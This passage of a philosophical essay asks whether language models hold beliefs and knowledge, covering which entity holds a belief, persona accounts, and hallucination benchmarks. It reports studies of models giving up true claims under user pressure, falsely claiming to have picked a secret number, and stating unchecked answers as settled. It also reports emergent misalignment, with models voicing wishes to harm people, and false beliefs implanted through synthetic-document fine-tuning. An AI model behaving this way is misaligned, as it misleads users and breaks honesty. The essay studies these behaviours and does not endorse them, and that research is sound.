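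The representationalist and the interpretationist disagree if the search fails. Suppose a model handled bets and screening decisions through unconnected processes that training had happened to make consistent. The interpretationist would still say that the model believed the patient was ill, while the representationalist would say that it only behaved as though it did, like a small version of Block's table. She is also stricter than the interpretationist about the medical risk calculator, for a different reason. The calculator has an internal number that stands for the probability of disease and drives its decisions, but that number isn't part of a wider system of representations that covers denials, combinations of claims and other subjects.

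Representationalists and interpretationists can also disagree when a model does have a representation of truth. UnifiedQA wrote more wrong answers after a run of wrong answers, while the probe still identified the right ones. If the probe was reading a belief, the representationalist can say that the model kept its beliefs and stopped expressing them. An interpretationist who looked only at the answers would say that it had lost some of its beliefs. She could instead attribute to it a desire to continue the pattern, but she would need evidence that it behaves differently in other contexts.

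Representationalists and interpretationists can also disagree about whether two models share a belief. Suppose that in 2025 GPT-5 and Claude had both insisted that there was a seahorse emoji, whatever anyone asked them, and that a researcher had trained a good truth probe for each model and applied it to the model's activations for "There is a seahorse emoji". If the reading had been high for GPT-5 and low for Claude, a representationalist would conclude that only GPT-5 believed in the emoji, and that Claude just had a habit of saying yes to such questions. An interpretationist would conclude from the models' answers that they shared a false belief.

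## Which entity holds the belief, and how lasting it must be

When someone says that GPT-5 believed there was a seahorse emoji, "GPT-5" could mean the weights, a conversation with one user, or the assistant character whose replies the model writes. The choice matters for one of the most common objections to attributing beliefs to language models, which is that they contradict themselves from one prompt to the next and change their answers when a user disagrees.

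Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested how hard a user has to push to make a model abandon a belief. They used five claims that hardly anybody doubts: the Earth is round, people have landed on the Moon, evolution is true, Madrid is the capital of Spain, and 2 + 2 = 4. In each conversation, a user denied the claim and kept pressing for twenty turns, changing tactics every time. The user might appeal to friendship, argue that the model could not check anything in its training data, or use the model's earlier concessions against it, but never gave evidence about the claim itself.

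The eight models available in October 2025 and their eight successors from February 2026 all gave way at least once. When a user asked DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 to be vulnerable and stop hiding behind its training data, it replied that the Earth was flat. Some of the newer models resisted such appeals but yielded to philosophical arguments. They agreed that their confidence was only a matter of statistical weight, applied that concession to the claim being tested, and then withdrew the claim. The results don't show how often this happens, because Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way if it accepted the falsehood or only suspended judgement in any one of five runs.

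Suppose one user has talked Claude into saying that the Earth is flat while, in another conversation, Claude is telling a schoolchild that it is round. If beliefs belong to the model, a single believer is contradicting itself, which may make us doubt that it believes either claim. If they belong to the instance, two believers disagree, as two people might, which is no reason to deny that each has a belief. Someone who attributes beliefs to instances still has to explain why the flat-Earth instance changed its answer, but people also change their minds, and we don't conclude from this that they have no beliefs.

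This defence is weaker when the two conversations are identical up to the point of disagreement. Suppose a thousand instances receive the same question about an emoji, in the same words, and half answer yes. The answers differ only because tokens are sampled at random, so any instance could as easily have given the other answer. That is a good reason to doubt that any of them had a settled belief.

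An interpreter also cannot posit a new believer whenever the answer changes. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report in *Where is the Mind?* that Goldstein and Lederman require an interpreter not to divide the system too finely. We therefore need some reason for choosing a believer besides avoiding contradictions.

### Models, instances and threads

Chalmers gives three reasons for denying that the thing we talk to is the model itself. A model is a mathematical function fixed by its design and weights, and it could exist even if no one ever ran it. It does not change during a conversation, although whatever we are talking to seems to learn from us. And its behaviour varies so much between contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits all of it.

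But the variation can be small on matters of fact. Smolin and Wilder sent each of their sixteen prompts about a patient to a separate instance, and the best models' answers suggest that those instances began with much the same opinion.

A particular computer is a worse candidate for the believer than the model is. A server in New York may process the first message of a conversation and a server in Texas the next, while each also handles many other users' conversations. It seems better to identify the believer with the instance, whatever hardware it runs on.

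Chalmers goes further because providers sometimes switch models mid-conversation, for example by sending a hard question to a slower reasoning model. He holds that we are talking to a thread, a series of instances that each take over the conversation from the one before. He wants an interlocutor to last through the conversation, to produce the replies itself, to be a single system, and to have coherent beliefs and desires that match the ones it appears to have. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* explains his view with the example of an Amazon shopping cart. The cart runs on machines all over the world, but a customer can rely on it to keep its contents, and nobody concludes that it isn't real.

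The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that the appearance of a lasting interlocutor is an illusion. Each step of a conversation is a separate event, perhaps in a different data centre, and he argues that only a written record connects it to the last one. He compares this to a doctor handing a patient over to a successor, who may have excellent notes but doesn't have her colleague's mind. Keeling and Street (2026) reply in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that the comparison doesn't fit two running copies of one model. If the new doctor had exactly the same memories and dispositions as the old one, she would presumably continue his mental life.

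Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by looking at how a model uses earlier text. As the model processes each token, it stores numbers at every layer in the KV cache, and it uses them when processing later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions. Some of the information carried forward resembles a plan. In one experiment, Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab ...", and it ended the line with "rabbit". Researchers found that a representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude had written the first word of that line.

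Birch could respond that the plan still carries over only through the written record. When a conversation moves to another server, the new server usually rebuilds the cache by running the transcript through the same weights, and it gets almost exactly the same numbers. So the transcript and the weights together determine the plan. But a doctor's notes provide a much looser link, because another doctor can read them and reach a different diagnosis.

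The link breaks when a different model takes over. The new model would build its own cache from the transcript, and after reading "His hunger" it might plan to end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a switch of model brings in a new mind, and they prefer the instance to Chalmers's thread. How much the switch matters seems to depend on the belief. The thread will keep the belief that Paris is the capital of France if both models learned it in training, and it will keep the user's name because that is in the transcript. It could lose anything the earlier model had worked out but not yet written.

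### Characters as real patterns

Keeling and Street disagree with Birch about where the interlocutor is. They think it is a character that exists in the exchange between the user and whichever models write its lines. They rely on Dennett's idea of a real pattern. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a shorter description than listing every detail. In the Game of Life, a computer simulation, simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off, and some groups of squares form a "glider" that travels across it. Anyone who tracks the glider can predict what will happen without working out every square. By Dennett's standard, a character has beliefs if attributing them is the most efficient way to predict the conversation accurately.

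Under this standard, we may count too many minds. Suppose Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons and Dragons. Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen, and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. Callum can predict the Queen's outbursts from her dislike of bards, but there are surely two minds at the table, not four, and Keeling and Street agree. An observer who attributes beliefs only to the players can predict the game just as well, and will do better if Callum stops to complain that Roberta has broken the rules.

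Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot's character isn't like the Queen, with the model as the player, because a model has no unified psychology of its own. Several models may generate one character's lines, and Keeling and Street cite evidence that outside dialogues even a post-trained model behaves much like a newly pretrained one. They also deny that the user is the player. In the film *Cast Away*, the stranded Chuck treats a volleyball called Wilson as a friend. If his brother joined him on the island, the two men would have no reason to agree about what Wilson thought, because nothing the ball did could correct either of them. By contrast, two users who predict that an assistant will refuse a request can both find out whether they were right.

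They argue that the character is a pattern in the conversation, so it can survive a change of model, just as the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride* survives when a new man takes the name.

Their argument is more convincing for a chatbot's usual assistant character than for a role the assistant plays. If a user asks Claude to play Aristotle and mentions chest pain halfway through, we should expect Claude to give modern medical advice. An observer would predict this if they thought of Claude as an assistant playing Aristotle, but not if they thought they were dealing with Aristotle himself. We can therefore test whether a character holds the beliefs it expresses by interrupting the performance, as we would with a person.

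### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe a related account that they use at Anthropic. To predict human writing well, a model has to keep track of people. In one of their examples, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and a model can continue the story sensibly only if it represents what each of them knows and wants. In pretraining, a model therefore learns to simulate many personas. Post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users mostly interact with. Marks and colleagues freely attribute beliefs to the Assistant but are wary of attributing them to the model, much as a reader can discuss what David believes without supposing that the author believes it.

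On this account, each training example teaches the model what sort of character the Assistant is. That would explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in general. For example, models fine-tuned to write code with security holes also expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so the training makes the whole character more malicious. If the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, the wider effect disappears, because writing it is then just following instructions. In a milder case that bears directly on belief, a model trained to use archaic names for birds stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were still the nineteenth century.

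Marks and colleagues also use the account to explain some contradictions. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it answered no and then corrected itself. They suggest that the model expected the Assistant both to answer no to suspiciously easy questions and to know arithmetic, so it wrote an incoherent character.

But the account still has to give the model some epistemic state. When an assistant miscounts the letter R in "strawberry", Marks and colleagues think the likely reason is that the underlying model doesn't know how many there are. An author can write a character who knows less than she does, but she can't give it correct answers that she has no way of working out. So even if the Assistant has the beliefs, we need facts about the model to explain which true beliefs it can have. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they leave open whether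 the model might have goals of its own behind the character.

### Persona and instance combined

Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" more narrowly, for a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that a model can return to in many conversations. They cite work by Lu and colleagues, who had three models play 275 roles, averaged the activations for each role, and looked for the directions in which the roles differed most. In Gemma 2 27B, four directions accounted for 70% of the variation. In all three models, the main direction ran from roles such as teacher and librarian to roles such as ghost and demon. A long conversation about the model's own experience gradually moved Qwen 3 32B away from the teacher and librarian end, until it claimed to be conscious.

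Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation of this kind and asked the model who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times. They then shifted the activations cached for the model's earlier replies slightly back towards the assistant, without changing the text, and it called itself a language model all ten times. So the persona depends at least partly on the cached activations.

They derive two views from this evidence. According to one, the instance-persona view, a mind lasts only while one persona is active in one conversation, so a model that drifts from assistant to ghost has been two minds in turn. One objection comes from the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed drastically after an iron rod went through his head, but who is usually regarded as the same man. Gage kept his memories, and the ghost can likewise access everything stored while the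 assistant was speaking. It would be odd for a new mind to begin with another mind's memories.

According to the model-persona view, everything a model does in one persona belongs to one mind, across all its conversations. This fits the reaction of a user who loses her account, gets the model to take on the same persona again and feels that she has her friend back. But two instances might receive incompatible reports of a recent event, and a single mind would then believe both. Beckmann and Butlin reply that such a mind would have many branches, and that different experiences would explain the different beliefs, as they do when a person believes one thing in May and another in June. This reply accounts for what instances learn from their users, but not for instances that answer an identical question differently, since their experiences have been the same. The view also requires personas to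 have clear boundaries, and the evidence for that is so far only partial.

| Holder of the belief | Two conversations give opposite answers | The answer changes within one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The model | One believer contradicts itself | One believer contradicts itself |
| The instance | Two believers disagree | One believer changes its mind |
| The thread, or the character in it | Two believers disagree | One believer changes its mind, even if the provider has switched models |
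| The persona in one instance | Two believers disagree | One believer changes its mind, or a new one replaces it if the persona has changed |
| The persona in all of a model's instances | One believer has conflicting beliefs in two branches, if the persona is the same | One branch changes its mind, or another believer takes over if the persona has changed |

Which entity we should say holds a belief may depend on what we want to explain. When a model learns something from a user, it is natural to attribute the belief to the instance. For what the model learned in training, it seems at least as natural to attribute the belief to the model or its usual persona as to the instance, because every new conversation starts with the same information.

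### Playing a part and holding a view

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) ran something like the test of interrupting the performance. They had Llama 3.3 70B take on fifteen personas, ten of them historical figures such as Darwin and five of them typical people of some period. For each persona, they wrote 120 false statements that the person would have accepted ("era-believed"), such as the claim that a luminiferous aether carries light waves. They compared these with false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected ("era-false"), because a method that merely made the model more gullible would affect both kinds alike.

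They scored statements with a truth probe, scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They called a rise in a false statement's score its lift. They also had the model assert each claim, then challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Finally, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it.

For simple persona fine-tuning, Sturgeon and colleagues trained the model on 300 questions answered in character. Character training, a more elaborate method, started from a short description of the person's voice and worldview. They trained the model to prefer answers that fitted this description, and then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself. For comparison, they also produced emergent misalignment by training the model on bad medical advice.

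| Training | Probe lift | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, the model played its character well, giving the character's identity in 98% of its answers to questions about who it was. But it usually gave up the character's false beliefs when challenged, often while still speaking in character, and the probe readings barely changed. It wasn't simply agreeing with every challenge, because it defended 65% of the true statements that the historical person would have accepted. By the standard that Keeling and Street apply to Dungeons and Dragons, it makes more sense to say that something was playing Darwin than that Darwin was there and believed in the aether. Playing the character still affected the model's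 answers, because it defended almost none of the era-false statements.

Character training had a deeper effect. The trained model defended the character's errors slightly more often than the misaligned model defended its own falsehoods, and it denied modern facts that the character could not have known. Emergent misalignment changed the probe's output the most, although the model's training had not included the claims tested, among them denials of historical atrocities. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, whereas emergent misalignment partly changes the model's view of the world.

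The comparison has some weaknesses. The misaligned model and the personas faced different falsehoods, and the +0.28 figure comes from the historical ones, on which the probe's scores changed most. The probe may also respond to how plausible a statement sounds. After persona fine-tuning, era-believed statements averaged 0.43, only 0.05 higher than before, so they must have scored well above ordinary falsehoods from the start. And the misaligned Llama gave misaligned answers to only 6% of open-ended questions, which is evidence against a thorough change of worldview. Still, the probe and the challenges roughly agreed. For the fine-tuned personas, the model defended about 7% of the claims with low probe scores and 27% of those with high ones.

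### Implanting a belief

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to give a model false beliefs without giving it a character. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the standard temperature is 350°F. They compared three methods. Prompting put a persuasive account of the fact in the model's instructions. Mechanistic editing altered the weights that seemed to store the original fact. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the false fact as true, and the researchers trained Llama on these documents and ordinary web pages.

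They measured the depth of a belief by its generality, its robustness and its internal representation. To test generality, they gave the model tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. A model that believed the claim about cakes should set a high temperature when writing code for a smart oven and allow for extra wear when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they either told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, or had Claude argue against the claim for four turns. To examine the internal representation, they used truth probes.

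Mechanistic editing did badly throughout, often changing one consequence of a fact but not the others. Prompting did well on generality, and a standard truth probe classified most of the prompted falsehoods as true, but the model often dropped them under scrutiny. Training on synthetic documents worked best. The model used all but the most absurd of the false facts in its work and defended them in argument, sometimes trying to convince Claude. A Qwen model given the same training was no better at noticing the errors when made to reason for longer. The belief about gravity was more fragile. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but could point out the error when asked to criticise a text containing it.

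Slocum and colleagues also trained a stricter probe, on a smaller Llama model, to find any difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. It detected most of the falsehoods and failed only on the most plausible ones from the synthetic documents. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the ones it detected, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have picked up on those.

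These methods also differ in which entity ends up with the belief. A prompt affects one instance, while fine-tuning changes the weights and so affects every later conversation. Prompted beliefs collapse under pressure, which Slocum and colleagues take to show that the model never really held them. But an instance that has just read that cakes bake at 450°F also has weights that favour 350°F. A cook in that position might briefly believe the new figure, then give it up for a good reason when someone told her to think again.

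Prompting changed the probe's output in this experiment, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues found little change when they prompted a model to be Darwin. The two teams used different probes and statements, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, we would expect a believer to change its mind when told that something is true, but not when told to act like someone who thinks so.

### Choices that nobody wrote down

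If an instance can have its own beliefs, it should be able to remember a choice that it hasn't announced. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) reports five games in which ChatGPT was supposed to pick a secret number and score a player's guesses against it. ChatGPT said every time that it had picked one, but there was never a number anywhere in the system. When the player later asked for the number, ChatGPT made one up in four games and said in the other that it had forgotten.

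A player can sometimes tell from the answers alone that a model hasn't kept to one secret object. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a game in which the model chooses one of 60 objects and answers questions about whether it is, for example, heavier or harder than some other object. If no object on the list fits all the answers, the model can't have been describing the same object throughout. In similar tests in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), agents that had only the public conversation could not keep a secret fixed, and several existing memory systems didn't help. Giving the agent a private place to write solved the problem.

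In the "rabbit" experiment, Claude did carry an unwritten plan forward, but that plan had to last for only one line, and it affected the words along the way. A secret number has to last for many turns, and a model can write "I've picked one" simply because players usually do. Birch seems to be partly right about systems without private notes. From one turn to the next, they rely mostly on the weights or the transcript, and they are bad at keeping an opinion they have never written down. An agent may therefore lose its suspicion about where a bug is unless it writes the suspicion down, but it will keep the belief that Paris is the capital of France, which is in the weights.

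### How stable human beliefs are

It would be unfair to require more stability of a language model than of a person. Sokol and colleagues did not test people over the same twenty turns, so nobody knows how many would have kept their beliefs. They rely on accounts of human core beliefs, which are beliefs that many others depend on, such as Wittgenstein's example "I have hands". A person who cannot answer a sceptic's argument against such a belief will normally keep it and assume that something is wrong with the argument. The models tended to keep a belief while they had a reply and to give it up once they had none, as people do on a subject they regard as open to debate.

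That is good evidence that the models did not treat these claims as core beliefs, but most human beliefs aren't core beliefs either. Someone who believes that a friend still lives in Germany will stop believing it as soon as she hears that the friend has moved, but she did believe it before. Human stubbornness isn't always a virtue either, since people often protect their core beliefs by rationalising and making excuses, as Sokol and colleagues note. We should want a model to keep saying that Madrid is the capital of Spain when a user offers only friendship as a reason to deny it, but we shouldn't require a model to rationalise before we say it has beliefs.

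A model that gives way may also be saying something it doesn't believe, like the employee told to treat a customer's word as final. Sokol and colleagues left out replies that a model openly presented as hypothetical, but they accept that some of the others may have been unstated pretence. After GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat, it described how the horizon and the sun would look, but it could have written the same description for a novelist without believing it. A more revealing test would be to ask it later in the same conversation to plan a flight from Sydney to Santiago, without mentioning the shape of the Earth, or to read a truth probe before and after it gave way.

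People also remember what they said yesterday and have to live with those who heard it, which gives them a stability that separate conversations lack. A closer comparison is Chanda, a character in the television series *Pantheon* whom Beckmann and Butlin use to illustrate the model-persona view. He is an engineer whose captors have uploaded his mind. They run many copies of him at once and wipe their memories every night. If a different visitor argued with each copy all day, the copies would probably disagree by evening, but we wouldn't infer that Chanda had believed nothing that morning. To find out what he believed, we would question the copies before the visitors arrived, in different words and during different tasks. We should test new instances of a language model the same way. If nearly all of them put the Spanish government in Madrid, whether they are answering a quiz or addressing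 a letter to the prime minister, then a change in their answers after twenty turns of pressure can show how easily they lose the belief, but not that they never had it.

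## When a model can be said to know

If nearly all new instances of a model place the Spanish government in Madrid, the model arguably believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain, which is true. Most philosophers would still ask how the model came to believe this before agreeing that it knows it, because a belief can be true by luck.

### Right by luck

Gettier's objection to the traditional analysis of knowledge relies on such luck. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) retell a standard example in *Defining Knowledge*. John sees an animal in a field, takes it for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. The animal is a dog, but there happens to be a sheep elsewhere in the field, out of his sight. His belief is true and he has a good reason for it, but he doesn't seem to know that there is a sheep there.

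A language model could be in John's position. Suppose a joke article reports that Unicode withdrew its seahorse emoji in 2019, dozens of news sites repeat the story as fact, and a model learns it in training. When a user asks whether there is a seahorse emoji, the model answers no. The answer is true, and the model learned it from sources that are usually right. But Unicode never had a seahorse emoji to withdraw, so the model is right only because its sources' mistake didn't affect the answer to this question. If the user asked whether there was a seahorse emoji in 2018, the model would wrongly say yes.

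A model can also be right without any source. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) wrote a second version of 142 factual questions, leaving out what each question was about. A question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They put both versions to five models with publicly available weights. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. When they answered, 48% of their answers matched the answer to the original question. Some incomplete questions still contained strong clues, but a model that answers "Apache" without being told which chief the user means has guessed, even though it is right.

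*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes another pattern, in which systems act correctly but explain their actions incorrectly. It treats this as luck, using Ernest Sosa's distinction between succeeding through competence and merely succeeding. But a wrong explanation is weak evidence of luck. Most cyclists stay upright through skill, even though they can't correctly explain how they do it. To show that a model was lucky, a researcher needs to examine what produced the action and whether it could easily have produced a wrong one.

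### Five definitions and how to test them

Fierro and colleagues turn five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions a language model must meet to know something. They count a model as believing a proposition $p$ if it gives $p$ high confidence relative to the alternatives, such as Berlin relative to Hamburg.

| Definition of knowledge | A model knows $p$ if | What a researcher would test |
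|---|---|---|
| True belief | $p$ is true, and the model believes $p$ and everything that follows from it, and nothing that contradicts it | Whether the model affirms $p$ in different words, accepts its consequences and never contradicts it |
| Justified true belief | $p$ is true, the model believes it, and people can at least partly interpret why | Whether the answer traces back to training documents, a chain of reasoning or a cited source |
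| Knowledge as a basic notion | $p$ is in the model's "knowledge bank" | Whether the model has a distinct component that holds what it knows |
| Intellectual virtue | $p$ is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth | Whether the model recalled the answer or guessed it |
| Successful prediction | The model probably has true beliefs about both $p$ and the relevant claims that follow from it | Whether the model is right about related facts, or about a task that depends on $p$ |

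Most research on what models know has used a weaker standard than any of these. A researcher gives the model the start of a sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is", and counts the fact as known if the model continues with "Berlin". Fierro and colleagues object that the same model may continue with "Hamburg" when the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany is called".

The true-belief definition comes from the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, who thinks that a lucky guess is not a belief, because beliefs belong to a system of related beliefs. The formal version of this definition is too strict, because anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem that follows from them, which no mathematician does. The prediction definition, based on J. L. Austin's work, is more realistic because it covers only relevant consequences. Researchers who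 edit facts inside models already use this kind of test. After changing the football team that a model assigns to Lionel Messi, they check whether its answers about the league he plays in and the country where he lives also change.

The model that learned about the emoji from the joke article would satisfy the true-belief definition if its beliefs were otherwise coherent. It would also satisfy the justified-true-belief definition, since a researcher could trace its answer to the news reports. The virtue definition, which follows Linda Zagzebski's work, is meant to exclude such cases. Zagzebski describes a careful judge who finds an innocent man guilty on fabricated evidence but sentences the real killer, because someone has secretly swapped the two men. The judge sentences the right man only by accident, so Zagzebski requires the virtuous act to bring about the success. The formal version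 of the definition mentions only the motive, so it seems to exclude neither the judge nor the model.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, of whom about 53 described themselves as philosophers, 38 as computer scientists and 2 as both. The two main groups preferred different definitions of knowledge, which seems to explain some of their disagreement about when a language model knows something. A philosopher and a computer scientist might therefore agree on everything GPT-4 does and still disagree about whether it knows that the Earth is round. Both groups were small, so minor differences between them don't mean much.

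### Starting from knowledge

Timothy Williamson thinks it is a mistake to search for what to add to true belief to get knowledge. On his view, called knowledge-first epistemology, knowledge is the basic notion and we should use it to explain belief. To believe the tree ahead is a sequoia is, roughly, to treat it as if you knew it was one.

The "knowledge bank" in the table is an attempt to apply this to language models. In its most extreme version, a model knows whatever it outputs. Fierro and colleagues call Williamson's view relativist, but that seems wrong, because he holds that nobody can know something false. In 2025 GPT-5 output the false claim that a seahorse emoji exists, which it could not have known on Williamson's view. A component that stored both true and false claims would be at most a bank of beliefs.

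On Williamson's view, we could ask directly whether attributing knowledge to a model explains what it does, without first establishing that it has a belief and then looking for a further ingredient. His example is a burglar who spends all night searching a house for a diamond. The burglar's persistence makes sense if he knew the diamond was there. If he only had a true belief based on a false tip, he might have discovered that the tip was false and left. Similarly, a coding agent that searches one folder for a bug may have misread an error log and happened to pick the right folder, in which case rereading the log may send it elsewhere. If it read the log correctly, further reading will probably keep it in that folder. An interpretationist who wants to predict how long the agent will search therefore has a reason to care whether it knows where the bug is.

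Williamson accepts that anyone who knows something also believes it, so on his view, any argument that language models lack beliefs is also an argument that they lack knowledge.

### A different kind of knowledge

Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, argue that attributing human-like knowledge to a language model is a category mistake. They consider belief, justification and truth, the three conditions in the traditional definition of knowledge. Belief is a mental state, and they think machines have no mental states. Justification requires reasons for thinking an answer correct, but a model's written reasoning shows only how it arrived at the answer. A model also produces text from statistical patterns rather than seeking the truth. They call what models have "knowledgeS", or simulated knowledge, which is structured text that reflects human writing and can help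 people learn.

Krzanowski and Lipińska's argument about truth seems to confuse whether a proposition is true with whether the model seeks the truth. The traditional definition requires the proposition to be true, and "Paris is the capital of France" is true whatever produced the sentence. Whether the model seeks the truth bears on justification or virtue. Their argument about belief assumes that only humans and some animals have the relevant mental states, which interpretationists and many representationalists reject. They also leave aside the theories that have replaced or amended the traditional definition, though they acknowledge that one of these, reliabilism, allows for knowledge in animals and machines. So even if their argument succeeds, it shows only that models lack knowledge as traditionally defined.

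The philosopher L. A. Paul also proposes a distinct concept for language models, but she places it in a taxonomy of knowledge that runs from simple animals to machines. Her earlier paper with Ilker Yildirim, *From task structures to world models* (Yildirim and Paul, 2023), introduced the idea of instrumental knowledge, which a model has if it responds successfully to a suitably wide range of prompts, with answers that are often roughly true and relevant. Yildirim and Paul contrast this with worldly knowledge, which includes most of our ordinary knowledge of facts and how they are related, and ask how far a model's instrumental knowledge can incorporate worldly knowledge.

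A model has instrumental knowledge of the Paris Metro if, after reading thousands of descriptions of journeys, it gives good directions between any two stations. If it also represents how the lines connect, it has at least some worldly knowledge of the Metro and can find a new route when a station closes. A model that had learned only common sequences of station names would be worse at finding one. The difference between instrumental and worldly knowledge is one of degree, since a model might represent the busy centre of the network well and the suburbs badly.

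Animals are a useful comparison because people already attribute knowledge to them, even though they can't defend what they know. A bee that returns to a patch of clover knows, in some sense, where the clover is. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that models have a kind of animal knowledge, in that they reliably pass on well-founded information but have no access to the reasons it is well founded. This description fits a chatbot that recalls the capital of Mongolia better than it fits an agent that can look up the capital and compare its sources.

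Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) uses Martin Davies's concept of tacit knowledge instead. Roughly, a speaker tacitly knows a rule of grammar if a single state inside her explains all of her judgements that fit the rule, even if she can't state it. Davies denied that neural networks could have such knowledge, but Budding argues that language models can. Block's lookup table would not have tacit knowledge, because it has a separate line for every reply. Tacit knowledge is therefore closer to what representationalists look for than instrumental knowledge, which any sufficiently successful system could have, however it worked inside.

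### Reliability and safety

Reliabilists hold that a true belief is knowledge if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For a language model, we can define the reliability of a way of answering as

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{true answers it produces}}{\text{all answers it produces}}.$$

A different condition is safety, which requires that the model could not easily have given a false answer in the same way. A model that answers no whenever users ask whether an emoji exists might be right 95% of the time if they ask mostly about things that have no emoji, such as seahorses. That makes it reliable for those users, but its "no" about the seahorse is not safe. Unicode regularly adds emoji and could easily have added a seahorse, and the model would still have answered no.

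A model's reliability also depends on how we classify its answers. A model may be right about 99% of European capitals, 90% of all capitals and 60% of the populations of capital cities. When it says that the capital of Latvia is Riga, any of these figures could be relevant, depending on whether we classify the answer as European geography or as facts about capitals. Reliabilists have the same problem with people, but with a model, a researcher can sometimes make progress by checking which answers depend on the same internal mechanism. Agreement with another model may also affect how much to trust an answer, depending on whether the two make the same mistakes.

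Safety is hard to apply to mathematics if we ask only whether the facts could have been different, since it could not easily have been false that 17 × 24 is 408. But the same method could have given a different number. A researcher can check this by asking the model the same question many times, since a model that writes 408 in six runs out of ten could easily have been wrong. She can also change the wording or use different numbers of similar difficulty.

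A researcher can test safety for facts that could have been otherwise by changing the facts. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) does this with two language models that can use tools to look things up. Each prompt leaves out a value the model needs, and two hidden versions of the world supply different values. For example, a prompt might ask whether an order fits the budget without giving the price of one item. A model that answers yes without looking up the price is right only in the world where the item is cheap. The prompt is the same in both worlds, so the model can't work out which one it is in from anything it has read.

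In one experiment with 64 cases that required evidence, the models presented 21 answers as established without having the evidence. Ten were wrong and eleven were right by accident. An automatic procedure then made the models look up the missing value in all 21 cases, which corrected the ten wrong answers and left the other eleven unchanged. Before the check, the models did not know even the eleven correct answers, because those answers came to depend on the missing value only after the models looked it up.

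### How often models guess

A model that lacks an answer can either say so or guess. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of difficult factual questions. A model scores a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for declining. The company's "hallucination rate" is

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions declined}},$$

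that is, how often the model answers wrongly when it does not answer correctly.

The leading models differ widely in how many of the questions they don't get right they answer wrongly. In the published results for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), the lowest rate is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, with 79% at its highest setting. Its net score of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong, which is roughly 57% of the questions it doesn't get right.

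Models that know more have not always guessed less. On the earlier version of the test, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, but its guessing rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By contrast, the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest rise in accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Models have improved greatly overall. When the test came out in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, giving barely more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

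The rate does not measure how much a model knows. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has a high rate, but out of 100 questions it gets about 79 right and 12 wrong, so about 87% of those 91 answers are right. A model with a rate of 4% that got only 40 questions right would give about two wrong answers, so about 94% of its answers would be right. It would know less than Claude Fable 5.2, but its answers would be more reliable.

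These figures also allow a rough estimate of how many right answers are lucky. Suppose that all 12 wrong answers are guesses, and that a guess is right with probability $g$. The expected number of lucky right answers is then

$$12 \times \frac{g}{1-g}.$$

If one guess in ten succeeds, lucky guesses account for between one and two of the 79 correct answers. If half succeed, they account for 12. Guesses at obscure names and dates seldom succeed, so most of the 79 are probably not luck. These estimates assume that every wrong answer is a guess, which is doubtful. A model that had learned the false story about the withdrawn emoji would answer wrongly without guessing, and Artificial Analysis's rate counts both wrong guesses and mistaken beliefs.

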